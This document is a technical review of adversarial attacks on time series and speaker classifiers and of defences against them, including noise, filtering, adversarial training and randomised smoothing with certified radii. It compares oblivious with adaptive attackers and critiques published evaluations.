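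Noise can greatly slow an attacker who can only query the network and read its scores. To estimate the gradient, the attacker can change one time step at a time and record how the score moves, which takes 501 queries for a 500-step series. If noise makes the scores fluctuate, the attacker needs 100 times as many queries to cut the resulting error to a tenth. At one query per minute, this increases the time for an estimate from about eight hours to about five weeks.

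An attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute network, as in Karim and colleagues' black-box attacks. The attacker can then add simulated noise or a simulated filter to the substitute and average over as many draws as necessary without querying the real system. How well this works depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker may also be able to infer the alteration from a black-box system, unless the defender keeps changing the alteration.

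A defence is hard to keep secret when there are few plausible choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about common methods of preparing inputs, and proposes encrypting the data with a secret key before classification. Encryption would hardly suit a time series classifier, which depends on the shape of the curve. Keeping the exact width of a low-pass filter secret also gives little protection, because a sufficiently slow perturbation passes through filters with a range of widths.

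Some designers intended such defences to be used with others. *Shield* (2018), which defends image classifiers with JPEG compression, describes its method as one layer among several. Layers help if each forces the attacker to give up something different. But Athalye and colleagues point out that combinations of defences are usually not much stronger than the strongest defence in them, and an attacker can include noise and a filter in the same gradient calculation.

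They also reject computing time as a measure of robustness, because a network is no harder to fool if the attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is reasonable when the attacker can prepare a recording in advance, but less so when the attacker has to alter sensor readings as they arrive. An attack with 1,000 iterations and 40 draws per iteration needs 40,000 gradients, which takes 40 seconds at one millisecond each. That attacker could instead prepare a universal perturbation beforehand, as Coda and colleagues did, and average over the defender's noise while computing it.

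## How much protection is left when the attacker is informed

Researchers developed these attacks mostly on photographs, so there is less evidence of how they perform on time series. The most useful experiment would be to attack a defended classifier for a UCR dataset, heartbeats or wearable-sensor readings twice under the same perturbation limit, once with an oblivious attacker and once with an adaptive one. The difference between the two results would show how much of the protection depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

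The main gap in the evidence is that experiments like this are hard to find for a filter or a single noisy copy. Li and colleagues and Han come closest. Both tested noise and smoothing on the 128 UCR datasets, but they give a single result for each pairing of attack and defence, so a reader can't compare an oblivious attacker with an adaptive one. Han ran the attacks for 1,000 epochs, which may be enough for the errors from single noise draws to cancel out, if the attacks were run through the defence at all. *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), also about time series, assumes an attacker who knows both the network and the defence, but leaves attack success rates against defences to future work.

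The remaining evidence comes from neighbouring fields and varies in how directly it applies. Identifying a speaker from a recording is time series classification, because the system receives a waveform and returns one of a fixed set of names. The CERN network is also a time series classifier, but its developers tested a different defence. Experiments on speech recognition and trajectory prediction are only analogous, because those systems produce a sentence or a path rather than a class.

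### Filters on voice recordings

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested 22 ways of altering a recording before classification. (This is not the group behind *ECGadv*.) Their first target was a widely used open-source system that had to identify which of ten people was speaking. The system is a statistical model rather than a neural network, but an attacker can still compute its gradients. It identified 99.8% of 1,000 test recordings correctly.

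The table shows the share of recordings that the system still identified correctly when the attacker did not know about the defence. FGSM and PGD could change each value of the waveform by at most 0.002. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit, but its confidence setting determines how far past the decision boundary it continues.

| Attack | No defence | Moving average | Low-pass filter | Added noise |
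|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 89.2% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 46.0% | 59.8% | 82.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | 6.5% | 96.8% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 10 | 0% | 65.5% | 59.7% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 20 | 0% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 88.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81.2% |

Both filters failed completely against PGD, even though the attacker did not account for them. Poor settings are unlikely to explain this, because Chen and colleagues had tuned each alteration to best balance accuracy on clean and attacked recordings.

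The Carlini–Wagner results suggest why. With confidence 0, the attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a filter that removes a small part of its effect restores the correct class. With confidence 50, it goes far enough past the boundary that the series is still misclassified after filtering. In the two-component example from the previous section, the filter removed 72% of the oblivious attack's effect. If that attack had moved the margin four times as far as necessary, the remaining 28% would still have been enough to change the class.

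The size of the perturbation is a poor guide to how much protection is left. Audio researchers measure it with the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the recording with that of the perturbation. At 30 decibels the perturbation has a thousandth of the recording's power, and higher values mean quieter perturbations. FGSM was the louder attack, at 28.5 decibels compared with 31.3 for PGD, but it left many more recordings correctly identified. FGSM took one large step, while PGD kept increasing the loss after the label had changed.

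The same problem could affect tests on the UCR archive, because SWAP also stops just past the decision boundary. If Li and colleagues generated their attacks without accounting for the filter, their SWAP results would show its best-case performance.

Chen and colleagues did not run adaptive PGD against these filters because the filters already gave almost no protection against PGD. They adapted the attacks that the filters had partly stopped, and every deterministic alteration with a usable gradient then protected less well, except against SirenAttack. This black-box method, which searches with a swarm of candidate perturbations, could not bypass the filters within the usual limit. With a limit ten times as large, its adaptive version lowered accuracy by at least 16 points.

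These results may not carry over fully to other time series. The speaker system converts the waveform into a compact description of its frequencies before classifying it. A voice also contains a wider range of useful frequencies than a day's electricity demand, so a defender could filter the electricity data more heavily. But a strong enough attack can survive a filter it wasn't designed for on any data where the filter has to leave part of the attacker's frequency range intact.

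### Noise on voice recordings

Noise looked much stronger than filtering in the same test. With noise added, the system correctly identified 81.2% of recordings under PGD, compared with none when undefended, but its accuracy on clean recordings fell by more than ten points. The system had not been trained with noise.

Most of this protection depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Chen and colleagues found that noise became ineffective once white-box attackers averaged their gradients over several draws of the noise or aimed for higher confidence. They also criticise an earlier comparison of noise with two learned methods for cleaning audio, because its attacks did not properly account for the randomness and so made noise look more robust than it was.

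Noise kept much of its value even against black-box attackers who knew about it. FAKEBOB estimates the gradient from the system's scores, which the noise changed with every query, and the same randomness misled SirenAttack's search. Kenansville still succeeded by removing weak components of the recording, which distorted it heavily, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of only 8.7 decibels. Chen and colleagues suspect that newer black-box methods, which don't need a smooth response from the classifier, would do better against noise.

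The measured protection depends on how many random draws of the noise the attacker averages over at each step. In a later test on a neural network with added noise, accuracy kept falling as the number of draws increased, and levelled off at about 50 draws. An evaluator who stops at ten draws could therefore overstate how much protection the noise gives.

### Noise in speech recognition

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, examined what noise contributes in more detail by defending DeepSpeech2, a neural network that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it for one pass over noisy recordings, added noise again during recognition, and combined the transcripts of 16 noisy copies of each recording by voting on each word.

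The attacker knew the defence and ran PGD for 50 steps, averaging 16 gradients at each step, or 800 in total. The next table gives the word error rate (roughly the percentage of words the network got wrong, with a maximum of 100%) on 100 recordings. Lower rates are better for the defender. The columns run from quieter to louder perturbations, and all the noisy versions use the weaker of two noise levels.

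| Defence | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Training with noise only | 12% | 50% | 64% | 82% | 100% |
| Noise at recognition only | 34% | 58% | 66% | 84% | 95% |
| Both | 11% | 30% | 46% | 57% | 82% |
| Both, with the vote | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% |

At 30 decibels, training with noise lowered the error rate from 89% to 64%, and also adding noise at recognition lowered it to 46%. Training with noise therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. The vote changed the results under attack by at most three points in either direction.

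The contribution from noise at recognition is more surprising. Gao and colleagues argued that once a network learns to handle noise, the noise no longer protects it. If so, the second and fourth rows should be nearly equal, but they differ by 18 to 25 points at every level shown. A recogniser may differ from the simple classifier in their proof, because a single pass of fine-tuning is unlikely to make its output independent of the noise. The attack may also have been too weak to find perturbations that work under noise.

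Olivier and Raj's appendix has evidence on this second possibility. They repeated PGD, without averaging the gradient, against the trained defence with the stronger noise. At 35 decibels, the error rate was 29% under this ordinary attack and 34% under the adaptive one. Comparing the appendix with their main results for this defence shows similar increases at louder levels, from 39% to 46% at 30 decibels and from 54% to 60% at 25.

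They present these increases as a reason to use adaptive attacks, and conclude that the remaining protection is real. The increases are fairly small compared with the gap between the defended and undefended networks, which supports that conclusion. But a comparison between 1 and 16 draws can't show that 16 are enough. The noise was also around ten times as strong as the perturbation at 30 decibels, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments noise that strong required many gradients. An attack with 50 draws per step and several hundred steps would be a better test.

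Attackers still succeeded when the size of the perturbation was not limited. In a targeted version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the attacker chose a sentence for the network to transcribe in place of the real one. This worked at a speech-to-perturbation ratio of 27 decibels on the undefended network, 14 on the trained defence with weak noise and 8 with strong noise. Fooling the defended network therefore took a perturbation with 4 to 9 times the amplitude. At 8 decibels, the perturbation has about 40% of the amplitude of the speech and is easily audible.

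A time series classifier might benefit less from the same defence. If an attack on a speech recogniser fails to change half the words, half the transcript is still correct. A classifier returns only one label, which changes only if the attack crosses the decision boundary, so the defence can't preserve part of the output. The result that probably carries over best is that the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

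### Averaged predictions of a vehicle's path

More recent work on driving reports large gains from noise, but the attacker probably did not take the noise into account. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict where a vehicle will go from its recent movements. The attacker drives that vehicle and changes its path slightly to cause a wrong prediction. The defence adds noise to 20 copies of the observed path and averages the predictions.

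The clearest gain was for the Trajectron++ model on recordings from German roundabouts. Its average error was 0.12 metres without an attack and 4.99 metres when the attacker could alter the path by up to 0.25 metres. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres to the observed positions reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres. Adding noise to the vehicle's steering and acceleration instead, and also training the model with that noise, reduced it to 0.49 metres. Without an attack, this version's error was 0.38 metres, about three times that of the undefended model.

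The effect of noise varied widely with the settings. On data from a driving simulator, the same position noise only lowered Trajectron++'s error under attack from 0.66 to 0.64 metres. On the roundabout data, strong noise in steering and acceleration raised it from 4.99 to 10.60 metres when the model had not been trained with matching noise.

Schumann and colleagues describe a PGD attack with access to the model, but they don't state whether its gradient passed through the noise and averaging. Some of their figures suggest that it did not. With strong position noise on the simulator data, ADAPT, the second model they tested, had an error of 6.58 metres without an attack and 5.72 metres under the strongest attack. An attack that accounts for the averaging should not make the defended prediction more accurate. The error also fell each time the attack's limit increased, which Athalye and colleagues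 list as a sign of a faulty evaluation. The figures are therefore better evidence about an oblivious or poorly adapted attacker than about an informed one.

### Attacks through normalisation and padding

Normalisation and padding also alter a series before classification, although nobody adds them as a defence. The CERN study gives the best available measurement of how much an attacker gains by accounting for such steps when attacking a real time series classifier.

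Fink and colleagues' network classifies windows of readings from two radiation monitors, taken while a crystal rotates, as showing full alignment, a weaker partial effect or neither. They limited the component of each perturbation common to both monitors to 0.10 of each channel's standard deviation, and the independent component to 0.02, based on the noise in real readings. They ran PGD with identical settings in two software packages, ART and Foolbox, and measured the share of 296 test windows whose label the attack failed to change.

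With ART, the fully informed attack left 83.8% of labels unchanged. An attack that treated the mean and standard deviation as fixed left 86.8% unchanged when Fink and colleagues checked its perturbations in the real system. An attack that ignored the padding left 91.9% unchanged. Accounting for the padding therefore doubled the share of labels the attack changed, from about 8% to 16%.

The uninformed attacks looked more successful before this check. The attack that ignored padding appeared to leave only 71.6% of labels unchanged, because its result included the effect of changing values that the real system always sets to zero. The most extreme case was an attack made directly on the normalised values, with no correction for either step, which appeared to leave 9.5% of labels unchanged when the checked figure was 76.7%. An evaluator who leaves out preprocessing can therefore make a classifier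 look far too weak, or somewhat too strong if the resulting perturbations are then used in the real system.

The software used to run the attack also affected the result. Foolbox's version of the fully informed attack left 79.4% of labels unchanged, 4.4 percentage points fewer than ART's. In Li and colleagues' experiment, filtering changed SWAP's success against InceptionTime by about as much. Small differences between defences on the UCR archive may therefore reflect the attack's implementation as much as the defence.

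Fink and colleagues also attacked a whole sequence of overlapping windows. The network classifies a new window after each reading, and operators look at how its class probabilities change during the scan. A single perturbation lowered the probability of full alignment across windows 190 to 205 and changed the prediction to the weaker effect. They demonstrated this on one recording, so there is no success rate, but it shows that a stream of overlapping windows doesn't necessarily protect a classifier.

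They didn't test random noise or a low-pass filter. An attacker could include either in the same gradient calculation, between the readings and the normalisation. The order would matter, because noise added before normalisation also changes the mean and standard deviation that the software uses.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked series, so the protection is in its weights and the attacker has no separate defence step to bypass.

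Fink and colleagues fine-tuned their trained network on new PGD perturbations. The share of labels that the attack failed to change rose from 79.4% to 86.2% at the original limits, from 87.2% to 91.9% at half those limits, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice the limits. Clean accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of one window. They also found that fine-tuning worked better than adversarial training from the start, but they give no figures.

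Chen and colleagues' study is more useful for judging noise and smoothing, because they combined each with adversarial training and attacked every version within the same limit. They used AudioNet, a convolutional network that identifies 251 speakers. Attacks on versions with random layers used the average of 50 gradients at each step. The figures are the percentage of 2,887 recordings that each version identified correctly.

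| Version of AudioNet | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 58.2% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training and noise | 95.6% | 61.1% | 59.2% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training and moving average | 93.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training and feature clustering | 97.8% | 93.7% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 39.9% |

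Adversarial training raised accuracy under the 100-step attack from 0% to 53.8%. Adding noise raised it by another 5.4 points, but adding smoothing instead lowered it by 10.7. With a low-pass filter added, the network never learned the task and identified only 2% of clean test recordings. The smoothing result is the closest thing here to an adaptive test of a filter on a neural network, and it doesn't support adding a filter to an adversarially trained classifier.

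The case for noise is stronger. Its clearest advantage was against the Kenansville attack, where the network with noise correctly identified 39.8% of the altered recordings. Adversarial training on PGD did nothing to stop this attack. Adding Kenansville's recordings to the training data didn't help either, and it reduced accuracy on clean recordings. Noise may be useful to a defender who expects several kinds of black-box attack.

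The 5.4-point gain against PGD is less certain. The fifth version in the table groups similar moments of a recording, starting from a random choice of groups, and replaces each group with its average. It seemed to keep 85.5% accuracy, but this fell to 60.6% when Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 of the recordings with smaller steps and 275 draws per step. Smaller steps also lowered the accuracy of adversarial training alone from 53.8% to 47.0%. The noisy version's accuracy stopped falling at about 50 draws, but smaller steps might lower it too, so its advantage could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

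These experiments also don't compare noise alone with adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues tested noise by itself on the older speaker system, which they couldn't train adversarially, and always combined noise with adversarial training on AudioNet. Comparing 81.2% from one system with 53.8% from the other would be a mistake, particularly since the attacker in the 81.2% test was oblivious to the defence.

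Adversarial training has two other weaknesses. It makes training slower, and the added time was large in Han's tests. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues report increases of up to tenfold on two large sets of recordings. Adversarial training also works best against the kind and size of attack the network trained on.

Dettmer and colleagues studied an attack in which the attacker strengthens or weakens each frequency band by a constant factor throughout a recording, which imitates the effect of a different microphone or room. Adversarial training made the classifiers more robust to this attack, but accuracy still declined when the attack exceeded the limit used in training. A low-pass filter would probably do little against it, since the attacker rescales frequencies that the classifier needs.

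### Cleaning the input with a learned model

A denoiser is meant to restore the original series before classification. Unlike a low-pass filter, it can learn what typical recordings look like, so it may remove a slow perturbation while keeping a slow feature of the signal. It can also be applied after noise is added, to recover some of the accuracy lost to the noise.

Olivier and Raj tried this second arrangement with an established formula for reducing noise in speech. With weak noise and no retraining or vote, the formula lowered the error rate on clean recordings from 34% to 23%, and the rate under attack at 30 decibels from 66% to 45%. SEGAN, a neural network for cleaning speech, did less well. They think this is because SEGAN had learned to remove everyday background noise, not the Gaussian noise that the defence adds.

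The result under attack probably makes the formula look more effective than it is. The attack used Athalye and colleagues' approximation for the cleaning step. That approximation suits steps that make small changes, but this step has to remove noise much stronger than the perturbation. Chen and colleagues found that the approximation failed against several kinds of audio compression that altered the recording substantially. They attribute the failure to a poor match between the approximation and the compression, and expect a better approximation to do more damage.

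Diffusion models, a newer option, learn to recover a signal from noise in many small steps. A defender can use one as a purifier, adding noise to a suspicious series and then reconstructing it. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) cites one such purifier for classifying events in power systems, designed to work in real time. To test such a purifier against an informed attacker, an evaluator would have to compute or closely approximate gradients through the reconstruction steps and average them over the steps' random draws.

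## The case for voting over many noisy copies, with a guarantee

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so tests alone can't establish how much protection it gives. Randomised smoothing is meant to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack used in testing. The defender classifies many noisy copies of a series, returns the majority label and computes a certified radius, within which no perturbation can change that label. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster way to compute such radii, points out that the guarantee holds whatever the source of the perturbation.

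### From noisy copies to a certified radius

The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that the network $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the following procedure.

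1. Train the network on series with fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added each time.
2. Classify a small batch of noisy copies of the new series and note the most common label, A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
3. Classify a second, larger batch of $n$ copies and count how many receive label A.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$, the probability that a noisy copy receives label A. The bound may be wrong with probability $\alpha$, usually set to 0.001.
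5. If the bound is above one half, return label A and the certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The second batch is necessary because a label may win in the first batch partly by luck, and a bound computed from the same copies would then be too high.

Training on noisy series is also necessary in practice. Noise with $\sigma = 0.4$ on a 166-step series has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.2, so nearly all the copies lie far from the original and are unlike anything in the training data of a network trained only on clean series. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy on photographs drops sharply without noise in training. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

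### The theorem

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g(x + r) = g(x)$ for every perturbation with $\lVert r\rVert_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The result still holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$. The procedure above simply takes $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

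With $\sigma = 0.4$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.4 \times 1.28 \approx 0.51$. An attacker could reach this distance on a 166-step series by changing every value by about 0.04. If the defender can show that no other label exceeds 5% of the votes, the radius grows to about 0.59.

Adding a perturbation $r$ to the series moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x + r$ without changing the cloud's shape. If the move is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Most copies could then have come from either cloud, which limits how much the network's votes can change. The proof relies on this overlap, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses it to explain why the bound doesn't depend on the network. With $\sigma = 0.4$ and a perturbation of norm 0.2, the two clouds share 80% of their probability, however long the series is.

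To turn this into a radius, one looks for the network that would lose the most votes. Moving the cloud makes a noisy copy $z$ more or less likely by the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r^\top (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert r\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $r$. The worst possible network therefore gives label A to everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to $r$, and another label to everything beyond it. If label A received a share $p_A$ of the original copies, this boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The perturbation moves the centre closer to it by $\lVert r\rVert_2$, and the share of votes for A falls to

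$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert r\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With any other network that has the same $p_A$, label A keeps at least this share of the votes. In the example above, it keeps at least 70% under a perturbation of norm 0.3 and at least 51% under one of norm 0.5.

With more than two labels, the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \lVert r\rVert_2/\sigma)$, by the same argument. Setting A's lowest possible share equal to the runner-up's highest possible share gives the formula for $R$.

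The guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows. No perturbation within the radius changes the vote, even if the attacker has the weights, the value of $\sigma$ and unlimited computing time, and averages gradients over a million draws. The defender only has to draw the noise independently of the perturbation.

In use, the defender has only the received series, which may already be perturbed. The certificate still applies because distance is symmetric. If the original series lies within the certified radius of the received one, both get the same label. The theorem does not guarantee that this label is correct.

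### What voting adds to the network

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be improved without further knowledge of the network. For any perturbation larger than $R$, some network with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ would change its label. The linear classifier is the simplest case. Its probability of a correct label under noise is $p_A = \Phi\big(m(x)/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2)\big)$, where $m(x)$ is the margin, so the radius is

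$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

This is exactly the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, and it does not depend on $\sigma$. The vote returns the same labels as the linear classifier without noise, so smoothing measures the classifier's robustness without increasing it. The result agrees with Gao and colleagues' one-value example, in which noise, training and a vote together reproduced the undefended classifier.

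A neural network can gain from voting because its boundary isn't flat. Suppose an attacker finds a wrong label at a distance of 0.2, in a narrow pocket that holds only 1% of the noisy copies. The undefended network fails there, but the pocket barely affects the vote. If the boundary were flat and at the same distance, 31% of the copies would get the wrong label when $\sigma = 0.4$. The certified radius would also be 0.2, so voting would not have helped.

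### How far 1,000 copies can reach

Sampling sets a limit on the radius even for a network that never wavers. If all $n$ copies receive the same label, the best available lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius can't exceed

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,000 copies, the bound on $p_A$ is about 0.993 and $R_{\max}$ is about $2.46\sigma$, or 0.99 for $\sigma = 0.4$. $R_{\max}$ rises to $3.20\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and $3.81\sigma$ with 100,000, so using a hundred times as many copies increases it by only 55%.

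If 950 of the 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.925, which gives a radius of about 0.58 at $\sigma = 0.4$. If $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.95, the radius would be 0.66.

A larger $\sigma$ raises the limit but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show this trade-off. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier was right on 67% of photographs and certifiably right on 49% at a radius of 0.5. Certifying any useful share at a radius of 3 required $\sigma = 1$, and the classifier was then right on 44% of photographs and certifiably right on 12% at that radius.

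A defender who needs only the label, not a certified radius, can use fewer copies and abstain when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can push the share for label A down to slightly over one half, which makes the defender abstain most of the time. The theorem still holds because the label hasn't changed, but abstaining this often is also a failure in an application such as heart monitoring.

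### A test on six UCR datasets

Dong, Li and colleagues ran the fullest test on time series classifiers in *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024), which shares its first author with *SWAP*. They found that smoothing alone gave only modest protection, and proposed an ensemble to improve it.

They used three simulated or sensor datasets and three of hand gestures:

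- ChlorineConcentration has readings from a water network, in 166 time steps and three classes.
- SyntheticControl and CBF contain simulated curves, with 60 and 128 steps.
- CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ record motion over 300 steps, in twelve classes.

For each dataset, they trained InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN and MACNN at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and certified each network at the same level it was trained at. They used 1,000 noisy copies per series and an error probability of 0.001.

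Their radius comes from an older bound, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, derived from the Rényi divergence. (This is not the group that compared noise with filtering on the UCR archive.) The Rényi divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it has an adjustable order $a > 1$. For the clouds of noisy copies around $x$ and $x + r$, it equals $a\lVert r\rVert_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Passing the copies through a network can't increase it, so the two sets of votes differ by no more than this amount. Li, Wang and colleagues then worked out the smallest divergence at which the winning label could change, and obtained the radius

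$$L = \sup_{a>1}\left[-\frac{2\sigma^2}{a}\log\!\left(1 - p_A - p_B + 2\left(\frac{p_A^{1-a} + p_B^{1-a}}{2}\right)^{\!\frac{1}{1-a}}\right)\right]^{1/2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this gives about 0.41, compared with 0.51 from Cohen and colleagues' formula. Cohen and colleagues proved that their bound is larger than the Rényi bound and can't be improved, although Dong and colleagues call the Rényi bound tight. A survey of such methods in *Position* (2025) also finds that Cohen and colleagues' approach has performed best.

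The next table gives results for InceptionTime with plain smoothing, meaning without an ensemble. Each entry is the average certified radius, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.4$ | $\sigma = 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.144 (82.1%) | 0.243 (59.5%) | 3.228 (54.8%) |
| SyntheticControl | 0.247 (99.7%) | 0.902 (99.7%) | 1.182 (98.7%) |
| CBF | 0.248 (99.9%) | 0.979 (100%) | 2.051 (93.1%) |
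| CricketX | 0.230 (82.3%) | 0.814 (83.1%) | 2.078 (78.5%) |
| CricketY | 0.226 (82.6%) | 0.776 (83.6%) | 1.562 (77.4%) |
| CricketZ | 0.237 (83.1%) | 0.825 (83.1%) | 1.983 (79.2%) |

Smoothing worked well on five of the six datasets, where raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.4 did not reduce accuracy and more than tripled the average radius. On CBF, the radius at both levels is almost at the limit set by the number of copies sampled, so more copies would have certified a larger one. SyntheticControl kept 98.7% accuracy even at $\sigma = 1.6$, although its average radius was slightly smaller than the 1.245 it reached at $\sigma = 0.8$.

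The published radii don't quite fit the stated method. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, with an error probability of 0.001, the Rényi bound can't exceed about $2.03\sigma$, or 0.81 at $\sigma = 0.4$. CBF's average radius of 0.979 is well above that and close to the maximum of 0.985 under Cohen and colleagues' formula. Dong and colleagues may have used that formula, in which case the certificates would still be valid, or their settings may have differed from those they report. The discrepancy should affect comparisons between networks and datasets less than the radii themselves.

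### An ensemble of fixed masks

The radius grows with $p_A$, so Dong and colleagues try to raise $p_A$ by making the network's output vary less between noisy copies. One known way to do this is a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts. Their ensemble had five networks and took about five times as long to train as a single network.

Their own method needs only one network. During training, a random mask sets about a tenth of the time steps to zero. For certification, they draw five masks once and use the same five for every series. Each noisy copy goes through the network once under each mask, and the average of the five outputs decides that copy's vote. They tested masks that remove either isolated time steps or whole segments.

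The reasoning behind this starts from the margin, the lead of label A over a rival. If the margin has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across noisy copies and is roughly normally distributed, label A wins with probability $\Phi(\mu/s)$. With two labels, the radius from Cohen and colleagues' formula is then $\sigma\mu/s$, so halving $s$ doubles it. Averaging $m$ outputs whose correlation is $\zeta$ multiplies their variance by

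$$\frac{1 + \zeta(m-1)}{m}.$$

With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its original value and the standard deviation to 77%. If $\mu/s$ was 1 before, $p_A$ rises from 0.84 to 0.90, and at $\sigma = 0.4$ the radius rises from 0.40 to 0.52.

Dong and colleagues assume that the masks leave the average output unchanged. They show one series from ChlorineConcentration where this roughly holds and the margin becomes less variable. However, averaging is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On that dataset, the isolated-step masks raised InceptionTime's average radius at $\sigma = 0.4$ from 0.243 to 0.532, a factor of 2.2. Averaging five outputs could produce a gain that large only if they were almost uncorrelated, but they all come from the same noisy copy, and any two masks both keep about 81% of its time steps. Training with masks probably accounts for much of the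 improvement.

A linear classifier supports the same conclusion. If its score is spread evenly over the time steps, a mask removes a tenth of the margin and a tenth of the noise. Averaging over five masks makes the radius about 1% smaller than using no masks.

Dong and colleagues fix the masks because they think the guarantee requires a network that always gives the same output for the same input. They reject dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, for the same reason. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem explicitly allows $f$ to be random. Drawing new masks for every noisy copy would therefore also give a valid certificate, provided the defender draws them the same way whenever the system classifies a series. Dong and colleagues note that results can depend on which masks are drawn, and drawing new ones for each copy might help with this.

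The masks helped less outside ChlorineConcentration. On CricketX at $\sigma = 0.4$, InceptionTime's average radius rose from 0.814 to 0.862 with isolated-step masks and 0.874 with segment masks, while the deep ensemble reached 0.862. Dong and colleagues also varied the share of time steps that the masks keep, and certified accuracy on CricketX was best when this share was high and the masks changed the series very little.

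LSTM-FCN generally did worse with masks. On SyntheticControl at $\sigma = 0.4$, isolated-step masks lowered its average radius from 0.873 to 0.800 and its accuracy from 99.3% to 95.7%. On CricketX, its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 68.7%, though its radius rose slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the network's recurrent part, which reads the series one step at a time and can be disrupted by a single missing value. A convolutional network can fill a gap from the neighbouring values.

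That explanation doesn't cover all the failures. On SyntheticControl at $\sigma = 0.4$, isolated-step masks also lowered InceptionTime's accuracy from 99.7% to 84.0% and MACNN's to 90.0%, and both models' radii shrank. At $\sigma = 1.6$, InceptionTime's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.0%, even though its average radius grew from 1.182 to 1.469.

### A large radius from a nearly constant answer

ChlorineConcentration has the largest radii in the study but the least useful classifiers. As $\sigma$ rises from 0.1 to 1.6, InceptionTime's average radius grows from 0.144 to 3.228, but its accuracy falls from 82.1% to 54.8%.

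At $\sigma = 1.6$, the smoothed networks have learned to give nearly the same answer whatever the input. Across the three networks, with and without ensembles, accuracy was between 53.7% and 55.1%, and the average certified radius was as high as 3.752. A program that always returned the largest of the three classes would score about as well, because that class contains 2,307 of the dataset's 4,307 series, or 53.6%. Every noisy copy would receive the same label, so with 1,000 copies the program's certified radius would be 3.94, the highest possible at that noise level.

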